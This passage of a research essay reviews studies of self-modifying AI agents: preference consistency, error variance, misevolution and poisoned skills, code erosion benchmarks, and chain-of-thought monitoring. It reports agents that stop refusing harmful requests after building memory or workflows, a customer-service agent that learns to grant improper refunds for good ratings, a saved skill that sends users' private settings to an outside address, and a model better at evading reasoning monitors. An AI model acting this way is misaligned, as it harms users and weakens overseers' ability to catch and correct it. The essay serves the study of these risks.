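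Repairing one failure didn't reliably improve results on new questions. The repairs raised the score when the researchers had planted errors in the instructions but lowered it when they hadn't, mostly by rewriting a line that controlled the length and format of answers. The model could fix the failure it was given, but it didn't account for what else depended on that line. Step 2 (finding surplus structure and removing it safely) involves the same difficulty, since a model that misjudges a line it rewrites could just as easily misjudge one it deletes.

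The tests meant to catch such mistakes may themselves be flawed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that faults agents pick up from flawed benchmarks often persist even after the agents evolve further on sound ones.

### Whether the improvements run out

An observer could predict the next version of a self-improving system more easily if its improvements had to slow down. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* sets out when this should happen. Let V₀ be the quality of a system's work at the start, B the highest quality it can reach, and η₁, η₂ and so on the gains it makes in each round. Then

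η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

For example, a system that starts at 0.2 and can't exceed 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, so at most 40 rounds can each add 0.01 or more. If it continues after that, its gains must shrink towards zero. It could keep improving at a steady rate only if the ceiling kept rising, which would require the set of programs it could reach to keep growing.

The paper argues that a new scaffold can let an agent produce programs it couldn't produce before, even though the model's weights stay the same. For instance, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and reuse it in later rounds to check patches that it couldn't check before. The paper also assumes that the weights set a limit that no scaffold can exceed. If both claims hold, the gains must eventually run out but may speed up before then, so an auditor can't infer steady behaviour from fixed weights.

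The Mendel Gödel Machine's rise from 50.8% to 93.3% makes the assumption about scaffolds plausible. But an agent with Python and a command line can write any program from the start, so "within reach" has to mean something like "likely to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts". The researchers admit that they can't measure this directly, and suggest counting how many tasks an agent can solve at least once in many tries.

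The assumption of a final ceiling is harder to assess. It holds trivially on a benchmark, where no score can exceed 100%, but that limit has nothing to do with the weights. Outside benchmarks, a scaffold could consult other models or, in principle, train a new one. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper envisages agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but doesn't test them. If the ceiling includes what such scaffolds can achieve, it might be so high that it rules out very little. If it excludes them, a system could exceed it without changing its original weights.

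The data fit the argument but don't establish it. In 401 real development sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But the same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the decline may not be caused by a limit on what the agents could reach. A better test would hold the model fixed, add features to the scaffold one at a time, and measure how the gains changed. The researchers propose this experiment but haven't run it.

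Even if the gains run out, only the next version's score becomes predictable, not its code. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program changed only to become faster, so it stopped changing when it ran out of improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps changes that leave its score the same or lower it, so its code could keep changing indefinitely, as evolved programs can even when they all have the same fitness.

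## Experiments on whether more capable models behave more consistently

Constantly changing code would matter less to an observer if a system's behaviour became more consistent as it improved. Omohundro expected this because contradictory preferences waste resources, which gives a system a reason to repair them. Researchers have looked for a similar trend by comparing language models of differing capability. One study found that more capable models stated more consistent preferences, but another found that their mistakes on hard questions were often less consistent.

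### Choosing between a kayak and a horse

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. These make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes the model seemed to value about equally. They swapped the order of the options and usually repeated each question ten times.

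They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for some wavering, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

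Circular preferences, like those of the agent that drove between three cities, don't fit any utility function. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were more decisive, and their fitted utilities better predicted answers the researchers had held back. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

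This supports the argument that an observer can predict a consistent system's behavior from its preferences without reading its weights, which is one of the arguments for step 4 (that a lean or readable system is easier to predict). It also supports the warning that consistent preferences needn't be the ones anybody intended. For example, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

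### Whether the preferences survive rewording

Some of this consistency might come from the way the researchers asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that surveys of models' cultural values often measure the survey's design, because the answers varied greatly with the presentation format. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

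The order of the options also matters. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it, and they average the answers from both orders to get a 50–50 preference. The utility model fit the averaged data much better, which supports their interpretation. But someone trying to predict the model's next answer would still need to know which option came first. Models may also decline to take sides when they can. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles models state with those their choices imply, leaves Claude out of the comparison because it was neutral too often.

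The main defence against the criticism about wording comes from *Utility Engineering* itself. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long stretches of software text. They ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and each model's utilities correlated strongly across all the versions.

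However, the correlation over the whole list can be high even if close options switch order when the wording changes. A model should prefer a free kayak to an asteroid strike under almost any wording, and enough pairs like that will keep the correlation high even if its choice between a kayak and a horse depends on the phrasing. These checks are therefore better evidence for the broad ranking than for fine comparisons such as the exchange rate between lives.

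In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen should want $7 to swap the mug for the pen. The models' answers to such questions didn't fit a single utility function. The questions were about other people's preferences, not the models' own, so the results don't refute Mazeika and colleagues, but they suggest that consistency in one question format may not carry over to another.

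The preferences may also have little influence on what a model does when it isn't being asked about them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly in return for good work. They concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour in other contexts.

### The same mistake or a different one

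Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether a failing model is more like an agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal or a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. The main measure is variance as a share of total error.

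For example, suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and several models each answer it ten times. One of the paper's formulas represents each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A model that answers A four times and B, C and D twice each has an average answer of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Since the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the model's squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The average squared distance between its ten answers and their average is 0.72. The other rows are calculated the same way.

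| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |
| A eight times, B and C once each | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 85% |

Of the two models that got four right, one keeps making the same mistake and the other makes several different ones. The model that got eight right has the highest variance share, yet it is easier to predict than either of them because it answers A eight times out of ten. A high variance share therefore means that an observer would have trouble predicting how a model will go wrong, not that the model is unpredictable overall.

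### Harder questions and longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' errors varied more when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the variance share was substantially higher among the longer attempts. This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes erratic mistakes, since a model might reason for longer when it is already confused. Giving models a larger reasoning allowance slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet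 4.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors on these questions, but bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors were more varied. Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on hard general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

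The researchers found the same imbalance in small networks they trained to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the model with a 60% variance share gave four independent answers each time and averaged them, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.18, and its variance share to 27%. This works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

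Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought training had given models roughly the right goal. They acknowledge that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how a capable model would fail if it had learned the wrong goal.

### Steady preferences and unsteady work

The two studies can both be right. An amateur golfer always prefers a lower score but may still make different mistakes every round. Similarly, a model could rank outcomes consistently when it has to give a one-letter answer, but make unpredictable mistakes during a task that takes hundreds of steps.

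The two papers also treat variation differently. Hägele and colleagues count switching between answers as variance. Their example is a question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose it because it was one of the most variable questions in their data. In *Utility Engineering*, a model that picked each option half the time would count as indifferent, and a utility function can represent indifference. That method can therefore find consistent preferences in a model whose individual answers are hard to predict.

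Together, these results support only a limited version of step 4. A more capable model's preferences may be easier for an observer to summarise, and it will probably succeed more often, but its remaining failures on difficult work may be no easier to predict.

### Following one agent through its changes

Comparing small and large Qwen3 models can't show whether a system's conduct becomes more consistent as it modifies itself, because they are separate models and people chose the training for both. To find that out, researchers have to test the same agent before and after it modifies itself.

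*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that could change their model, memory, tools or workflow. The paper defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour.

To test changes to the model, the researchers examined models that had trained on tasks the models generated themselves. Every one became less safe on the safety tests, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In the two models they tracked through 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and was no longer cautious about phishing sites.

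In a test of memory, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model worked through software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned, while its weights stayed the same. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and carried out 0.6%. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9%.

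Memory could also cause sudden changes. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. An observer extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted this, whereas the gradual decline during self-training would have given some warning.

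To test the effect of workflow, the researchers used a search procedure that rearranged the steps an agent followed when writing code. After 20 rounds, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%, and carried out 83.1%, up from 54.4%. The new workflow looked innocuous, as it made three separate attempts at each problem and combined them. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which was sometimes the most harmful.

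A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the agent always preferred an answer to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did, or

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of the time. That is close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured, although attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. The workflow was short and readable, but a reader could easily have approved it without noticing this consequence.

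The results for tools are harder to interpret as a change in conduct. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases when they made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of outside software projects that contained hidden malicious code. These are serious weaknesses, but without a baseline, they don't show how far the agents had drifted.

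An agent that becomes less safe can become either harder or easier to predict. An observer who guessed that the coding agent would refuse a harmful request would have been right 99.4% of the time before it built up its memory and about half the time afterwards. The agent with the new workflow now carried out most harmful requests, which made it easier to predict, but only for an observer who had tested it again.

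### Habits that agents save as skills

Many agents now save procedures from past work as "skills", usually text files that they can look up later. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the past work includes something harmful. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook, which is a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves changes. The user asks for the hook to send private settings to an outside address, and for the agent to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent sends their private settings too.

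Researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They reset everything except the skill library between tasks, so any later change had to come from the skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Without the learned skills, harm in the new session was close to zero.

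Most of this harm depended on the malicious tasks. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a separate test of two combinations, the rate was already 16% before any malicious tasks but rose to 35.3% after three. Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments give more reason than these results to think that ordinary experience corrupts an agent, though saving text files and retraining a network could go wrong in different ways.

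Anyone can read these files, but when a language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, the average scores were mostly between 3 and 4 out of 5. Readable files still helped the researchers build a defence, in which a second model deleted or narrowed unsafe passages and the system ranked risky skills lower when choosing which to reuse. In the new session, this cut one agent's harm rate from 21.3% to 4%, but also cut the share of harmless work it completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version kept nearly all of the useful work, with a harm rate of 5.3%.

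It is less clear whether such repairs would last. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when a repaired agent starts changing itself again. A harmful procedure might survive in another skill the agent had derived from the original one, so deleting the original file and passing a test soon afterwards wouldn't show that the agent would no longer follow the procedure.

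## What software and frontier models in use show

People have been modifying software for much longer than agents have been modifying themselves. In 1974, the computer scientists Meir Lehman and Les Belady began to formulate what they called laws of software evolution, based on how large programs changed over the years. The first law is that people must keep adapting a program or it will become less useful, because the world in which it is used keeps changing. The second, the law of increasing complexity, is that a program people keep changing grows more complex unless someone works to keep it simple, according to *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016).

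### Programs that have to keep changing

Lehman treated programs with an exact specification, such as the sorting program, as a special case. A programmer could tidy the sorting program once and never touch it again, because the definition of a sorted list does not change. A payroll program has to follow the tax rules, and each new rule may add a special case for people whose circumstances fall between the old rules and the new ones. An AI agent that does varied work for people is much more like the payroll program. The early picture of a mind settling into a lean, final design therefore fits a fixed job better than a changing one.

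Later studies mostly support Lehman's second law, with many exceptions. *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis* notes that earlier research largely agreed with Lehman but mostly covered proprietary software, often one system at a time. For open-source software, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) cites several studies in which three of the laws, including those on size and complexity, held for most but not all projects. A 2010 study of 108 fairly small projects gives the second law less support. It measured how much the parts of each program depended on one another and how poorly the contents of each part belonged together. Complexity rose in one group of 38 projects, but the overall results suggest that a program can grow without becoming more complex.

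Complexity can also build up outside the program. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found partial support for the second law in collections of shared code packages, if one measures complexity by the number of dependencies per package.

Even the rough size of a program's next version is also often hard to forecast from its history. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) found that most open-source projects grew unevenly, although Lehman had expected growth to be statistically smooth. A project's entropy, a measure of its information content, might stay level for 200 saved changes, or double within 50 and then fall by 10 to 50%.

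### Why people put off tidying

*Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) explains that if nobody manages a program's complexity, maintenance takes more and more effort and the program's capacity to grow declines. But tidying has to happen now, while skipping it makes later changes harder.

Suppose a programmer needs 20 hours to simplify a module, which saves an hour on each later change. The work also has a 10% chance of breaking something that takes 50 hours to repair, so the expected time is 25 hours, recovered after 25 changes. By then the programmer may have left or the company may have replaced the program, whereas a new feature would please customers this week.

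Cheap hardware makes it easier to wait for faster computers instead of making software more efficient. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in 1995 that software was slowing down more quickly than computers were speeding up, partly because customers couldn't tell essential features from merely pleasant ones. One would expect this from Omohundro's resource balance principle.

AI could change this calculation in either direction. If an agent untangles the module and a person spends one hour supervising, the total expected time falls to 6 hours, which is recovered after 6 changes. But if agents also make the later changes, tangled code wastes less of people's time. Tidying might then save only six minutes per change, and it would take 60 changes to recover the 6 hours. The calculation also leaves out the time of auditors, who may be the people who most need the code to be clear.

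### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when coding agents have to build on their own earlier decisions. An agent writes a program from a description, then receives new requirements one at a time and extends the program to meet them. The 36 problems have a total of 196 of these stages, called checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for five more programming languages, so an agent that built Python into every part of its design would have to rewrite a lot. The agent never sees the tests or the quality scores, and it starts each checkpoint with only the code and the new requirements.

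The researchers measured two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns. This is close to surplus structure. Structural erosion is about how the program is organised. They give each function f a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f),

where CC, or cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent routes through the function, usually one more than the number of decisions in it. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

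Suppose a program has one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 200. It also has ten small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 25 lines, with a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 50%. A new requirement needs eight more decisions and 50 more lines. If the agent adds them to the large function, erosion rises to 63%. If it divides them equally between two new functions, erosion falls to 44%. Both programs could do the same thing, but a person could read the second a piece at a time.

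Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%, and no agent passed all the tests on any problem from beginning to end. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard library, but the last used a handwritten loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

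The same measures rose less often in 473 human-written Python projects. Erosion increased in 53% of the projects with enough history to judge. It grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as in the human projects. The comparison is rough, because a checkpoint always adds a feature, whereas the researchers sampled saved changes from the human projects, many of which were already mature. Still, the gap is large enough to be evidence against the idea that programs stay tidy just because an AI writes them.

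However, the standard prompt gave the agents little reason to tidy their code. It calls for a program that fully meets the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." When a different prompt discouraged clutter and very large functions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34. But its code passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. Under this prompt, most models' code started out better but still deteriorated as requirements accumulated. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved.

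Eroded code also did the agents little harm. Erosion at one checkpoint was almost uncorrelated with passing the tests at the next (−0.02) and only weakly correlated with the cost of the next change (0.17). Program length correlated more strongly with cost (0.50), though this may be partly because later checkpoints are harder. An agent that paid for its own computing might therefore have some reason to keep its program short, but much less reason to divide it into pieces that a person could follow.

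Newer models have improved more on verbosity than on erosion. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, had listed several of them on the leaderboard it hosts, *SlopCode Bench*, by November 2026.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents in the original tests, average | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 with the prompt against clutter | 0.21 | 0.21 |
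| GPT-6 Sol, extra-high effort | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra's code has less redundancy than the average human project, but much more of its complexity is in large functions, which makes it harder to understand piece by piece. Astra's erosion also varies with effort, and is 0.70 at the medium setting. The leaderboard averages results over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse with each change.

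### Agents that clean up

Coding agents do tidy code in real projects. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 51,412 instances of agents reorganising code in open-source Java projects. About 26% of the agents' saved changes were explicitly meant to reorganise code, and the most common stated reasons were to make it easier to maintain or read. Much of the work was local, and the structural improvements were statistically significant but small. This is compatible with Orlanski and colleagues' results, because an agent can make many small repairs while the overall design deteriorates.

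The most capable agents may now be able to do the larger repairs too. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) required agents to rewrite the part of a document editor that let several people work at once, which had crashed repeatedly and which the company thought needed a complete redesign. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while two experienced human engineers scored 89 and 96. These scores suggest that step 2 (finding surplus structure and removing it safely) is becoming less of an obstacle for ordinary code, though the test covered only one program and the company ran it itself. People had also already decided that the system needed a rewrite, so the result is only weak evidence of whether an agent would choose to do one.

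### When AI writes most of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

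The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how clear that code is. Anthropic defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. Its staff don't all agree, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the report. The company expects it to be better within a year. These are opinions from people who know the code well, but Anthropic doesn't provide a measure of readability.

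A codebase could become harder to understand as a whole when engineers merge code faster, even if each line is as clear as before. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Reading all the new code at the old pace would take eight times as long. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check proposed changes as well. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

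There is also evidence that AI makes neglected maintenance worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work, so it probably wouldn't have been done without Claude. The fixes made the system more reliable but didn't necessarily make its code simpler.

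In another test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Omohundro expected this kind of optimisation to produce code no human programmer would write, but Anthropic reports only the speed-ups, so it isn't possible to tell whether he was right.

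All of this code is separate from the models. It trains them, tests them and delivers them to customers, and it could become very clear without making the weights it produces any easier to understand.

### What the models write down

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in something close to ordinary language before they answer. Developers can have another model monitor these steps for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably such monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The written steps provide only limited transparency, since they may leave out much of what the model computes, but people can use them without decoding any weights.

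OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. On OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. An observer might therefore have more reason to expect Astra to behave well, but be less likely to catch the exceptions by reading its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's written reasoning.

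The trend continued in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold concerns what a model can do, not how much it contributed to its own design, so meeting it does not show that self-improvement made the model better at evading monitoring.

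OpenAI also changed Astra's network design to a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers several times. This lets a network do more computation without storing more weights, but the extra passes leave no written record. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They were not necessarily concerned that the loops had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

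If those fears are justified, efficiency favours the less readable design here, as it did with the weight-sparse transformers.

### What researchers can read without asking

A more encouraging finding came the same summer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some of a model's internal activity represents concepts it is ready to put into words. They found these representations with the Jacobian lens, which measures how internal activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*).

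In simplified form, let h be the list of numbers that describes the activity at some point in the network. For each word w, let g be a list of how much, on average, a small increase in each of those numbers raises the model's tendency to produce w later on. The reading for w is then

g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + …

Suppose there were only two numbers, 2 and 1, and that adding one to the first raised the tendency to produce "spider" by 0.5, while adding one to the second lowered it by 0.2. The reading for "spider" would be 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A high reading would suggest that the model represented the concept internally, whether or not it produced the word.

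This could help with the problem OpenAI describes. The lens might detect a consideration that a model left out of its written reasoning, much as the Qwen model's middle layers registered an injected concept that its answer denied. The lens may not work against a model that is trying to evade it, and the OpenAI results are a reason to test that before relying on it.

The lens also covers only part of the model's processing. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers. On Bownds's account, most of the model's processing lies outside these representations and remains automatic and inaccessible. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brains adjust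 their posture. An auditor using the lens might therefore learn what a model was representing without learning what processing produced it.

The discovery doesn't show that models have become easier to read, either. Researchers found the representations in 2026 because they had built a new tool, and older models might already have contained them. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to Anthropic's systems.

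### Who chose the changes

Developers still set the aims of training, so these models can't show how a system would change itself if it were in charge. Monitorability fell even though OpenAI measures it during training, studies what affects it and describes preserving readable reasoning as a core goal. This is discouraging because it means readability can decline even when developers want to keep it, but it isn't evidence that the model preferred to be opaque. Astra differed from Sol in capability, training data and how OpenAI graded its behaviour, and any of these could have contributed.

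Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that built the models. OpenAI's report of a decline is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product. Anthropic's forecast that Claude will soon write clearer code than its engineers deserves more caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include an outside evaluation of monitorability, by the UK's AI Security Institute. But outsiders can't retrain Astra without the loops, or with a different reward, to find out what made the difference.

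A direct test would start with two copies of one model and give both the same training aims and computing budget. People would design the changes to one copy and an AI the changes to the other. After several rounds, the same auditors would try to explain and predict how both copies behave.
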